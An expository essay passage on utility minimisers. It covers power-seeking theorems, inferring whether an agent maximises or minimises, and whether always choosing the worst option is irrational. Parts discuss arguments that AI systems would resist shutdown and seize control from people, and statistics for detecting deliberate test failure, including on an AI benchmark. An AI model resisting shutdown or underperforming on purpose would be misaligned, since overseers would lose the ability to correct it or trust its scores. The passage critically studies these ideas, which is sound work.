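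Whether minimisers keep their options open can depend on which set of reward functions is considered. An example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player explores a temple and collects items. Turner and Tadepalli first let the reward depend on the screen shown after 1,000 steps, and allow any screen to have any reward. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it. A maximiser therefore leaves the room for most of these reward functions, and so does a minimiser, for the same reason.

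Now suppose that the reward is the total value of the items the player holds at the end, and that every item has a positive value. In the first room, the player can finish empty-handed or with a key. By exploring three more rooms, it can also finish with a sword, or with both a sword and a key. A maximiser that can get both leaves the first room, because together they are worth more than the key alone. A minimiser wants to finish empty-handed, which it can do without leaving. Swapping the values of the key and the sword doesn't change what the minimiser does. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a rearrangement can move values only between items, and an empty inventory is always worth 0.

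How likely an agent is to choose a given move depends on whether utilities are assigned to actions or to the states in which the agent can end up. At the start of the game, the player can choose among five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If utilities are assigned to actions, a maximiser and a minimiser each choose something other than "down" in four fifths of the assignments. If utilities are assigned to states instead, and every action except "down" leads to death, each agent chooses "down" in most assignments.

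Keeping options open also takes skill. According to Turner and Tadepalli, the learning algorithm DQN doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no reward for items can redirect it to the other rooms. A minimiser with the same limitation would also stay there, even if it could get lower utility in the other rooms.

### Results that hold for every utility function

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power without rewards for single steps. Tarsney describes a situation by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that the agent can still bring about from it, and a larger set means more power. He then asks which situation an agent with a randomly drawn utility function is more likely to choose. The random draw must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no region of possible utility functions, and give zero probability to functions that value every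 outcome equally.

Tarsney assumes that agents maximise, but the results also hold for minimisers. If u runs from 0 to 1, a minimiser of u is a maximiser of 1 − u. Replacing u with 1 − u preserves all three conditions on the draw, and the results hold for every draw that meets those conditions.

If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, neither a maximiser nor a minimiser can lose by choosing the first, whatever its utility function. A randomly drawn agent of either kind is strictly more likely to choose the larger set of lotteries than the smaller one. Almost every agent strictly prefers the larger set if it extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other.

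For example, suppose three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. In the weak position, the agent must accept a lottery that gives each outcome a probability of 1/3, so its expected utility is 5. In the strong position, it can change this lottery by moving 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. The maximiser moves it from the worst outcome to the best, which raises expected utility to 6, and the minimiser does the reverse, which lowers it to 4. Both therefore choose the strong position, even though they have the same utility function.

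They will also take risks to reach the strong position. Suppose an attempt fails with probability p, and failure brings the outcome the agent likes least, which is 0 for the maximiser and 10 for the minimiser. The maximiser tries if 6(1 − p) > 5, and the minimiser tries if 4(1 − p) + 10p < 5. Both conditions reduce to p < 1/6. Tarsney points to this willingness to take risks in answer to the complaint that such results are too elementary to matter.

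Survival often fits this pattern. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery left. If a living agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, staying alive takes no options away, and neither a maximiser nor a minimiser has a reason to prefer death. This condition fails in the game that gives a reward for every step. A player that keeps playing can't get the low total of a short game, so the minimiser would lose its favourite option by surviving.

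Real choices rarely add options without removing any. Tarsney therefore also compares sets after relabelling the outcomes, as the orbit argument does, and gives an example with three outcomes. Going up leads to outcome 1 with probability 1/2, outcome 2 with 1/3 and outcome 3 with 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 in the lottery reached by going up, it becomes the first of these two lotteries, so going down gives more power in this sense. A maximiser goes up if outcome 1 is better than outcome 2 and down if it is worse. A minimiser does the reverse, so only one of the two agents takes the position with more power whenever those outcomes differ in value.

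Some situations can't be ranked by power at all unless we know something about the agent's goals. In another of Tarsney's examples, an agent can either remove one outcome and face an even lottery over the rest, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The expected utilities for ten outcomes are:

| Utilities | Agent | Remove one | Triple one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
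| Nine worth 1, one worth 0 | Maximiser | 1.00 | 0.92 | Remove |
| Nine worth 1, one worth 0 | Minimiser | 0.89 | 0.75 | Triple |
| One worth 1, nine worth 0 | Maximiser | 0.11 | 0.25 | Triple |
| One worth 1, nine worth 0 | Minimiser | 0.00 | 0.08 | Remove |

Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes very good. Such an agent wants protection against the few bad outcomes, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the few good ones. Negating the utility function turns one type into the other, because each set of utilities in the table is 1 minus the other. If most of the functions that designers write have a few excellent outcomes and many poor ones, then minimisers of those functions are easy to please and will value different kinds of power than the maximisers do.

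Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem. A maximiser with absolute power can get the highest-utility outcome and a minimiser the lowest, so neither can do better in any other position. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and much less predictive for agents in a world of many competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

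### Do the theorems support fears about AI?

Researchers developed these theorems out of concern that advanced AI systems would resist shutdown and take control from people. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems are too weak to justify this concern, because an agent that keeps its options open needn't pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it.

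The gap is just as wide for minimisers. To predict that one would harm people, we would need to know what it minimises and which options it has. Thorstad (2024) also objects that many of the theorems consider agents without much moral understanding. Better understanding would not always help with a minimiser. One that minimised a moral scale would need to understand the scale well to find the worst outcome, much as an engine that plays to lose needs to know which chess moves are good.

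A more technical objection is that the results depend on how someone divides the world into outcomes. Thorstad's 2026 paper replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents tend to go there, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. One could reject this conclusion because a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland's states, but then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too.

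The Pac-Man figures are open to the same objection. Suppose someone distinguishes three ways of being caught by a ghost and gives each its own utility. The game hasn't changed, but three of the five outcomes now mean death, and each agent survives in only 40% of the assignments. Both die in 30%, which was impossible with a single death outcome, and both survive in 10%. A player who didn't care how it died would give all three deaths the same utility, and most of the assignments counted here don't do that.

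Thorstad further objects that an agent acts on its own utility function, not on rearrangements of it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. One rearrangement swaps these values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had it. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 creates many more rearrangements in which a maximiser commits a crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Someone who knew that an agent minimised Thorstad's actual values would predict murder without counting rearrangements.

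Turner has since come to share some of these doubts. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, criticises arguments that infer what training will produce from the number of possible results. One counterexample is a neural network trained on 992 worked problems in adding four-digit numbers. Almost all the functions that fit those problems get most others wrong, so counting functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, yet trained networks learn to add. Turner describes both power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments and regrets the thousands of hours spent on the theorems. The 2022 paper already warns that an agent trained with a reward may not end up pursuing that reward. Likewise, training a system to lower a score needn't produce a minimiser of that score.

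These criticisms concern the step from "most functions in each orbit" to "probably this agent", not the mathematics. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also treats the theorems as describing tendencies across goals rather than facts about any fixed agent. It describes one attempt to connect the theorems more closely to a particular agent by considering only goals consistent with that agent's training. This is more realistic than counting every rearrangement, but it still assumes that training gives the agent some such goal. Tarsney's results for larger sets of lotteries show, without any such count, that extra options can't hurt, but they apply only when gaining power doesn't rule out anything the agent wants.

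The choice of reward functions matters especially for minimisers, because people rarely write these functions at random. They usually reward progress and give little or nothing for failure. In ordinary Pac-Man, the score rises as the player eats and stops rising when the player runs out of lives. A minimiser of that score has good reason to steer into the nearest ghost, even though minimisers survive with two thirds of the reward assignments in the simplified game.

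## Can an observer tell a minimiser from a maximiser?

A Pac-Man player that keeps steering into the nearest ghost may be minimising the game's score, or maximising minus the score. If the observer knows what the score measures, these two descriptions mean the same thing. The difficulty comes when the observer has to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour, as people do with one another and some machine-learning programs do with people. An observer who then gets the sign wrong will conclude that the agent is trying to avoid everything it wants.

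### Reversing the planner and the reward together

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to know why. In their terms, the observed policy is p(R), a planner p applied to a reward function R. Every planner has a negative, defined by

−p(R) = p(−R).

In words, the negated planner reverses the sign of every reward and then does whatever p would do. If p always finds the policy with the highest total, −p finds the one with the lowest. When the negated planner receives the negated rewards, the two minus signs cancel:

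−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) therefore produce the same policy. Suppose we see the dispatcher send the motorbike on clear days and the van on icy ones.

| Weather | Option | R | −R | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Van | 5 | −5 | |
| Clear | Motorbike | 10 | −10 | Yes |
| Icy | Van | 5 | −5 | Yes |
| Icy | Motorbike | 0 | 0 | |

She may be taking the highest R each day or the lowest −R. Watching her in new conditions doesn't show which. If she gets a bicycle worth 7 in any weather, she will switch to it on icy days whether she maximises R or minimises −R, because 7 is higher than 5 and −7 is lower than −5.

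Her mistakes also don't show whether she maximises R or minimises −R. Suppose she always forgets the last option on her list, and on a clear day the list is van, bicycle, motorbike. She forgets the motorbike and sends the bicycle. The negated planner, given −R, converts it back to R, omits the motorbike and also sends the bicycle.

Some other ambiguities in inferring rewards are less serious. For example, the choice of units doesn't matter. And if the observer knows that the agent acts optimally, watching it in enough different environments removes much of the remaining doubt. But the sign of the rewards stays ambiguous in every environment because the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

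If there are no limits on the planner, the observer can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's one-line proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the rewards are. For all the observer knows, the dispatcher's reward is highest when every parcel is lost, but its planner ignores the reward.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner p and reward function R by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Their Proposition 8 shows that if (p, R) fits the observed policy, then (−p, −R) also fits and is about equally complex. Adding an instruction to reverse both signs turns a program for either pair into a program for the other, and that instruction is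 short in any reasonable programming language.

"About equally" still allows small differences in program length, and these can matter. In a common version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's initial probability, so a pair that needs ten more bits starts out about 1,000 times less likely. But which pair is longer depends on details of the language that are unrelated to what the agent wants, such as whether a reward or a cost is easier to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also concede that someone could design a language in which the correct pair is written "0" and every other pair needs a very long program. Their result assumes that nobody has designed the language this way.

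A preference for simplicity can also lead somewhere worse than the wrong sign. For any policy π, let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to every other action. Lemma 6 in the paper lists three pairs that fit π:

- A planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything. The dispatcher wants nothing and acts by reflex.
- The greedy planner, with R_π. She wants to do exactly what she does.
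- The anti-greedy planner, with −R_π. She dislikes exactly what she does, and always takes the action she dislikes most.

A short program can build each of these from π. Any pair that fits π must contain enough information to generate it, so no other pair can be much simpler than these three.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that a believable account of a person is more complex. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what the buyers wanted would have to specify how much of each offer was bias. People also disagree about what counts as bias. In Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, participants differed on which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.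 A believable account therefore contains information that isn't in the behaviour, and a strict preference for simplicity counts against it.

An observer might instead choose the explanation under which the agent makes the fewest mistakes. This excludes the anti-greedy pair, since a dispatcher who dislikes everything she does scores 1 less at every step than she could. However, the greedy planner with R_π makes any behaviour look perfect, so an observer using this rule would conclude that nobody ever makes a mistake.

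### What a wrong sign can cost

Suppose the observer wants to help the dispatcher by choosing for her. A policy's regret is the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the observer follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

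Reversing the sign is enough to prove this. Let R be the reward function that allows the largest regret, and call that regret D. It is the gap between the highest total and the lowest total that any policy can get under R. If the helper's policy gets a total of V under R, its regret is

highest − V.

Under −R the best available total is minus the lowest, and the helper gets −V, so the regret is

V − lowest.

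The two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. With the three original options, worth 6, 5 and 0, the sum is always 6:

| Helper's choice | Regret if she wants high U | Regret if she wants low U |
|---|---|---|
| Motorbike | 0 | 6 |
| Van | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong address | 6 | 0 |
| Coin toss between motorbike and wrong address | 3 | 3 |

No choice, random or not, brings the larger of the two figures below 3.

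The bound concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that the two signs are equally likely. A helper who is 99% sure that the dispatcher wants her parcels to arrive can send the motorbike with an expected regret of only 0.06. But that confidence must come from something other than the dispatcher's choices, which fit both signs equally well.

### Normative assumptions

An observer can tell a minimiser from a maximiser only by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can deduce them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be. People often agree in their judgements of what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some assumptions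 of this kind.

Programs that infer rewards often use one such assumption, Boltzmann rationality. Reversing the signs of both the utilities and the temperature leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so requiring a positive temperature determines the sign of the inferred utilities.

This assumption is stronger than necessary because it treats all mistakes as random. If someone repeatedly makes the same mistake, the program interprets it as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a 2019 method promising. It starts with a noisily rational planner and then adapts it to an agent with systematic biases, so its starting point already leans towards the maximising interpretation.

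A single known preference could be enough to tell whether an agent is maximising or minimising. If we know that the dispatcher wants higher pay, and we see her take the better-paid of two jobs, then her planner isn't reversed, at least for pay. We can then infer what else she wants from her other choices, if we also assume that the same planner governs them. That assumption may be wrong, since someone can be shrewd about money and self-destructive about everything else.

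### Rival representations

Philosophers faced a similar problem in asking what representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, show about a person's mind. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Lyle Zynda pointed out that preferences consistent with maximising expected utility are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

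*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a version of Zynda's example that replaces each probability p with c = 9p + 1 and values an option by adding up c × u − u over its possible outcomes. For the motorbike, the 60% chance of success becomes 6.4 and the 40% chance of failure becomes 4.6, so its value is (6.4 × 10 − 10) + (4.6 × 0 − 0) = 54. The van is certain to be late, so its c is 10 and its value is 10 × 5 − 5 = 45. These values are 9 times the expected utilities of 6 and 5, so the agent's choices don't change.

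Beliefs and utilities can also compensate for each other directly. If we choose a number f for each state of the world, divide the state's probability by f and multiply the utilities in that state by f, every product in the expected-utility sum stays the same. Suppose the dispatcher thinks clear weather has a 60% chance. With f = 3 for clear weather and f = 0.5 for ice, we can describe her as giving clear weather only a 20% chance and ice an 80% chance, while caring far more about what happens on clear days:

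- Motorbike: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0 = 6.
- Van: 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5.

*Realism and Representations* keeps all such multipliers positive, but the algebra requires only that f isn't zero. With f = −1 in every state, the probabilities become −0.6 and −0.4, and the utilities −10, −5 and 0:

- Motorbike: (−0.6) × (−10) + (−0.4) × 0 = 6.
- Van: (−0.6) × (−5) + (−0.4) × (−5) = 5.

The dispatcher now appears to maximise with a reversed utility function and negative degrees of belief. If we require beliefs to be ordinary probabilities, we can move the minus sign to the decision rule and describe her as minimising −U. To rule out both descriptions, we have to require that beliefs are probabilities and that agents maximise, and we can't justify either requirement from her choices.

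One response is that these are all the same description in different notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is plausible if utility only summarises choices. But if utility describes something in the agent's mind, a description can fit every choice and still be false. For example, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) note in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic.

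They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his actions, unchanged. Holmes now greatly values putting Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still acts to keep her safe. A representation theorem still assigns him his old utilities, because it depends only on his preferences. If such a Holmes is possible, the assigned utilities fit his choices but not what he actually values. Denying that such a mind is possible requires a claim about psychology that the theorem doesn't contain.

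Meacham and Weisberg doubt that preference alone fixes belief and desire, since both are also tied to emotions such as fear and anger. People who know that cockroaches are harmless will still leave a room rather than brush one off a desk. Emotions could therefore provide evidence about the sign of an agent's utilities. If the altered Holmes felt disappointed whenever Adler was safe, that would be evidence that he has Moriarty's utilities.

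### Lewis on interpretation

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his body, and asks how we could work out from these facts what he believes, wants and means. Lewis proposes six principles, two of which bear on whether Karl maximises or minimises utility.

The Rationalization Principle requires us to attribute to Karl beliefs and desires that make his actions reasonable. In Lewis's more exact version, what Karl does should have the highest expected utility of the alternatives, given those beliefs and desires. The principle therefore requires us to interpret the dispatcher who sends the motorbike on clear days as a maximiser of R rather than a minimiser of −R.

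The Principle of Charity requires us to represent Karl as believing and desiring what we think he should, given his upbringing and evidence. It favours R over −R because most of us think parcels should arrive. The two principles give the same result for this dispatcher.

The principles conflict over the dispatcher who always writes the wrong address. If we interpret her as a maximiser, she wants to lose parcels, which is an uharitable reading. If we interpret her as wanting the parcels to arrive, she is acting against her own desires. She may instead believe the addresses are right, which would make her reasonable and well-meaning but mistaken. This explanation is plausible if someone gave her an outdated address book, but not if every customer has complained. Lewis accepts that sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the principles, and that several compromises may then be equally good.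 But he denies that two very different interpretations could both satisfy them perfectly. If someone proved otherwise, he would conclude only that a principle was still missing.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis shows why matching an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its beliefs and values, even if we assume that everyone maximises. Suppose the dispatcher never learns how customers react to their parcels. We might say she gives a 90% chance to a pleased customer, which she values at 10, and a 10% chance to a distraught one, which she values at 0. Now swap the two probabilities and the two values, so that she expects distraught customers and values their distress at 10. The expected value is 9 in both cases, so her choices stay the same. Lewis concludes that we need a principle of charity to choose between such interpretations.

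Part of his solution is that some properties are more natural than others, and we should prefer to attribute desires for the more natural ones. For example, we should attribute to someone a desire for a long life rather than a desire for a long life unless they were born on a Monday. This helps rule out contrived desires but doesn't help much with reversed ones, because a late parcel is about as natural a thing to want as a punctual one. To decide whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it, we have to rely on the principle of charity's assumptions about what it is reasonable to want.

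One objection is that these principles select the interpretation we find most sensible, which may not be true of the agent. If having desires means being interpretable as a maximiser, then by definition no agent can minimise its own utility. Meacham and Weisberg make a related complaint about defining utilities by a representation theorem. Any agent that has such utilities already maximises them, so telling it to maximise expected utility is pointless. Lewis requires people to conform to the principles only more or less, so his theory allows occasional lapses, but not someone whose every choice goes against her desires.

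In a 1983 postscript, Lewis wrote that he had posed the problem too individualistically by considering only facts about Karl. Facts about other people could help us tell whether Karl pursues what he wants or avoids it. If a brain state makes almost everyone pursue food, and the same state makes Karl avoid it, we have some reason to think that Karl wants food and that something has gone wrong.

### Evidence that can settle the sign

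An independent measure of U, such as the rules of chess or the customers' own valuations, is the most direct evidence of whether an agent minimises or maximises U. The argument about double negation no longer applies, because it requires the observer to be free to reverse the reward function. But the measure only shows whether the agent minimises or maximises that particular utility. For example, a dispatcher who minimises the customers' utility may be maximising her own.

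An agent's statements about its goals can also help, though they need interpreting too. If a dispatcher says she wants parcels to arrive, that is evidence if we understand her language and she has no reason to deceive us. A dispatcher who lost parcels out of spite would probably say the same. Under Lewis's principles for language, we similarly presume that people normally say what they believe, unless they have some special reason for deception or secrecy.

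A third kind of evidence is how the agent works inside. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only the policy, so their results don't apply to someone who can open up the machine. Consider two programs for choosing among the van, the motorbike and the wrong address:

- Program A stores 5, 6 and 0 and picks the lowest.
- Program B stores −5, −6 and 0 and picks the highest.

Both programs choose the wrong address, and no test of their choices could distinguish them, but anyone who can read the code can see the difference. But the code alone doesn't show that program A minimises utility, because the numbers it minimises could be costs. We also need to know what the numbers measure, which we can learn from how the program computes them, where they came from or what else it uses them for.

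An observer who can examine how the losing chess engines work can tell that they are minimisers. Comparing the inverted version of Andscacs with the original would reveal the reversal. In WorstFish, the way Stockfish computes its scores shows that high scores are good for the player, but the final step chooses low-scoring moves.

Knowledge of a human brain would be harder to use, since nobody labelled its parts or kept an earlier version for comparison. Lewis gave his observer every physical fact about Karl and still thought the observer would need principles of interpretation.

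### Telling a minimiser from a guesser

Once an independent measure is available, very low scores become informative. Suppose someone answers 20 true-or-false questions and gets every one wrong. A guesser has a ½ chance of missing each question, so the chance of missing all 20 is

(½)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. Getting all 20 right by luck is exactly as unlikely. Someone who scores 0 has almost certainly drawn on information about the answers, and anyone who wants a perfect score can copy that person's paper and reverse every answer.

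Our confidence that the person failed on purpose should depend on how common deliberate failure is. Suppose one test-taker in 10,000 knows all the answers and is trying to fail, while everyone else guesses. After 20 misses, the odds are about 105 to 1 that the person is trying to fail. After ten misses, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the person is guessing.

A score of 0 reveals less on a multiple-choice test than on a true-or-false test. With four options per question, a guesser gets all 20 questions wrong about once in 315 attempts. Scoring 0 also takes less knowledge than scoring 20, because the test-taker needs to recognise only one wrong option per question. On a true-or-false test, both scores take the same knowledge, because recognising the wrong answer also identifies the right one.

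Most real scores are less extreme. Someone who knows the answers to 80% of the questions averages 16 out of 20 when trying to do well and 4 when trying to fail. Guessing usually produces a score near 10, so the further a score is from 10 in either direction, the stronger the evidence of knowledge.

The same calculation applies when someone repeatedly has to pick the better item in a pair. *TASTE* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge research proposals, has 92 such pairs. A guesser averages 46 correct choices, with a standard deviation of √92/2, or about 4.8, and scores between 37 and 55 (roughly 40% to 60%) about 95% of the time. A score of 45% is therefore no sign of a preference for the worse item. A score of 33%, or 30 correct choices, would be hard to explain by guessing, since a guesser does that badly less than once in 1,000 attempts.

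Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one will score low by chance. If 20 candidates each guess at random on 92 pairs, there is nearly a 40% chance that at least one gets 36 or fewer right. Anyone who picks out the lowest score afterwards has to allow for this, or test that candidate again on new pairs.

A score far below chance rules out guessing, but it doesn't prove that the test-taker was trying to fail, because people doing their best can also score very low on questions about popular misconceptions. Giving the test-taker the correct answers separates the two cases, since an honest test-taker will then score well and a minimiser will still get everything wrong. An honest test-taker will also get everything wrong if the examiner has mixed up "true" and "false" on the marking sheet, so it is worth checking the sheet first.

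## Is an agent that always picks the worst option irrational?

A student who knows the answers and wants to pass, but deliberately gets every question wrong, follows a strict rule. Her choices meet all the usual conditions of consistency, yet most people would call her irrational. An economist who inferred her wishes from her choices might conclude that she wants to fail and is pursuing that goal effectively.

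### Consistently doing the opposite

In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen argues against the idea that rationality is just consistency. He imagines someone who always does the opposite of what would help her achieve her aims. Her choices are consistent, but Sen thinks we could hardly call her rational.

Utility minimisers support his argument, because they satisfy conditions such as the weak axiom of revealed preference just as maximisers do. If one student always tries to pass and another always tries to fail, the second satisfies every condition of this kind that the first does.

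In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (2012) argues that nobody can properly justify, or even interpret, conditions for consistent choice without referring to something outside the choices. He accepts that there are still practical reasons to use such conditions.

In another of his examples, which appears in a New York Review of Books review of his book *Rationality and Freedom*, a man is cutting off his toes with a blunt knife. An economist who asks only for consistency can do little more than suggest a sharper knife, because the man's behaviour is consistent and serves his goal if he wants to be rid of his toes.

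The man's action suits an aim that seems mad, while the student's action defeats a sensible one. Sen's own account of rationality covers both cases because it requires people to examine their objectives as well as their actions. As Osmani explains, this includes asking which preferences one would prefer to have. On reflection, the student would say that she would rather act on a ranking that puts passing first. The man might stand by his ranking, and if he has gangrene he might be right to do so, but he would still be wrong to use a blunt knife.

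### The reply from revealed preference

Economists who start from preferences can ask whether someone's choices satisfy them. Revealed preference theory starts from choices instead, and a preference ordering is only a formal summary of them. On this view, Sen gave the student's utility function the wrong sign. If failing has a utility of 1 and passing a utility of 0, she is a maximiser who always gets what she prefers.

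If utility only summarises choice, this reply is correct, since no consistent agent can then minimise its own utility. But the reply also makes being a maximiser much less impressive. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes a trader who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The trader seems to have paid threepence to end up where they started, but we can still model them as a maximiser who values a banana more than an apple at time 1, a carrot more than a banana at time 2, and an apple more than a carrot at time 3. We can redescribe any behaviour in some such way, so Bales concludes that calling an agent a maximiser gives no information about its behaviour unless we limit the utility functions it could have.

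Economists can impose a limit by deciding in advance what counts as the same outcome, for example by treating an apple as the same outcome at any time. The trader then fails the consistency test, but the student still passes. To count her as a minimiser, we need a different kind of limit, based on which outcomes she regards as good.

Economists who accept the reply also can't treat her choices as evidence of her welfare. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen objects that economists use a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices. In the passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says that someone with no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool". The student's interests, welfare and idea of what should be done would all rank passing above failing, and only her choices would rank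 failing first. A school that concluded from her answers that failing was good for her would be using "preference" in two senses.

Sen has to assume that people's aims can differ from what they choose. This is easy to accept if the student defeats herself only in exams, because the rest of her life shows what she wants. It is harder to establish if every choice she makes goes against her aims, because we would then have to rely on something like her distress when the results arrive.

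Some stricter tests are still based only on behaviour. *Rational choice* proposes one for sequences of decisions. An agent's choices are rational if and only if any outcome they could lead to is one that the agent would have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes of the sequence. A minimiser can pass this test if it plans well. The minimiser that delivers a new customer's first parcel so that it can lose his valuable second one passes, because it would also have picked that outcome from the full list. The short-sighted minimiser that loses the first parcel fails.

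### Money pumps and Dutch books

Another common way to argue that an agent is irrational is to show that someone could make it lose for certain. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts, that leaves it worse off whatever happens. The trader with the apple accepts such a series if an apple is equally good at all times. A Dutch book is a set of bets that does the same to an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

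Bales defines exploitation as a guaranteed loss of something the agent values, and takes an agent's preferences to be its dispositions to choose. By these definitions, an agent that minimises its money is not exploited when it accepts £9 for a £10 note. After a hundred such trades it has certainly lost £100, but it prefers, in this sense, to have less money, so every trade has given it what it wanted.

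To exploit a money minimiser, we would have to make it richer. Suppose its preferences among foods are circular, like those of the trader with the apple. It will accept a penny with each swap because it wants the new item enough to put up with the money. After three swaps it has its apple back, plus threepence it didn't want. An agent that consistently minimises a function U of its food and money can't be exploited this way. It accepts a trade only if U falls or stays the same, so no series of trades can leave it with the same apple, more money and a higher U. A maximiser is safe for the same reason, since it accepts a trade only if U rises or stays the same.

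Dutch books also work against both maximisers and minimisers. Suppose a maximiser and a minimiser of money both think there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain, which is inconsistent because the two chances must add up to 100%. One ticket pays £1 if it rains and another pays £1 if it doesn't, so each agent values each ticket at 60p. If the price is 59p, the maximiser buys both tickets from the minimiser, because the maximiser expects to gain a penny on each and the minimiser expects to lose a penny on each. The maximiser has paid £1.18 for tickets that will certainly pay £1 between them, so it is sure to end up 18p poorer and the minimiser 18p richer. Each result is a guaranteed loss by the agent's own standards.

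If both had put the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 40%, the maximiser would have paid at most £1 for the pair and the minimiser would have accepted at most £1 for it, so neither could have suffered a sure loss. These arguments give minimisers and maximisers the same reasons to have coherent beliefs and preferences, but they give a minimiser no reason to start maximising, or a maximiser to start minimising.

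Even the case for consistency is incomplete. According to Bales, philosophers have found exploitation arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. The closest is an argument that an agent violating continuity may pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small chance of some benefit, which is odd but not a guaranteed loss. The minimiser of logarithmic wealth is such an agent, because it would accept any fortune in exchange for the tiniest chance of total ruin.

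Bales asks whether advanced AI systems will come to behave like maximisers because they would otherwise lose too much to exploitation. He doubts it, partly because being exploitable matters only if someone is likely to take advantage of it. This point is even stronger for a money minimiser with inconsistent preferences, because exploiting it means giving it money. Ordinary traders have no reason to do that and would rather buy its gold at a penny an ounce.

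Such a trader would be exploiting the agent in the everyday sense if the agent needed the money. But Bales points out that people usually exploit one another in this way through economic power, threats, false information or better knowledge of the market, and that consistent preferences don't protect against these.

Suppose that a woman values money, in Sen's sense of having it as an aim, but always picks the trade that loses the most. She meets every formal condition but loses everything she values. Money-pump arguments show that some inconsistent agents can suffer a sure loss, but not that consistent agents are safe from one, unless we define what an agent values by what it chooses. To say what is wrong with her choices, we have to return to their conflict with her aims.

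### Aiming at what one judges bad

Many philosophers have denied that anyone could be in this position all the time. They hold that whenever people act intentionally, they take what they are doing to be good, a thesis known as the guise of the good. Tenenbaum's *The Guise of the Good* traces it back at least to Plato, and Kant called a version of it an "old formula of the schools".

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe supported this view by considering how people explain their actions. If a man pumping water says he wants it to flow a mile further south, we can still ask why. If he says it will reach children who have no clean water, we don't need to ask further. Anscombe calls an answer like the second a desirability characterisation. She thinks we couldn't understand a man who collected all the green books in his house, spread them out on the roof and said he did it for no particular reason.

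Suppose the dispatcher says that she wrote the wrong address because it was the worst option. We would want to know why that appealed to her. If the customer had cheated her, we would understand, but she would then be pursuing revenge as a good. If she insists that it appealed to her only because it was the worst, she is in much the same position as the man with the green books.

Defenders of the thesis often compare action with belief. To believe something is to take it to be true, and it is hard to make sense of someone who says, "It's raining, but I don't believe it." They argue that doing something intentionally similarly involves taking it to be good. People often believe falsehoods and do bad things, but on this view they take the falsehoods to be true and the bad things they do intentionally to be good.

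Weakness of will seems an obvious counterexample, as when a student watches a whole series on television although she thinks it would be better to revise. Tenenbaum replies that "taking" something to be good needn't mean believing that it is best. Just as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them, the series can still seem good to the student. She is irrational because she acts on that appearance. But she isn't a minimiser, because she could do worse things with her evening than watch television, such as stare at the wall.

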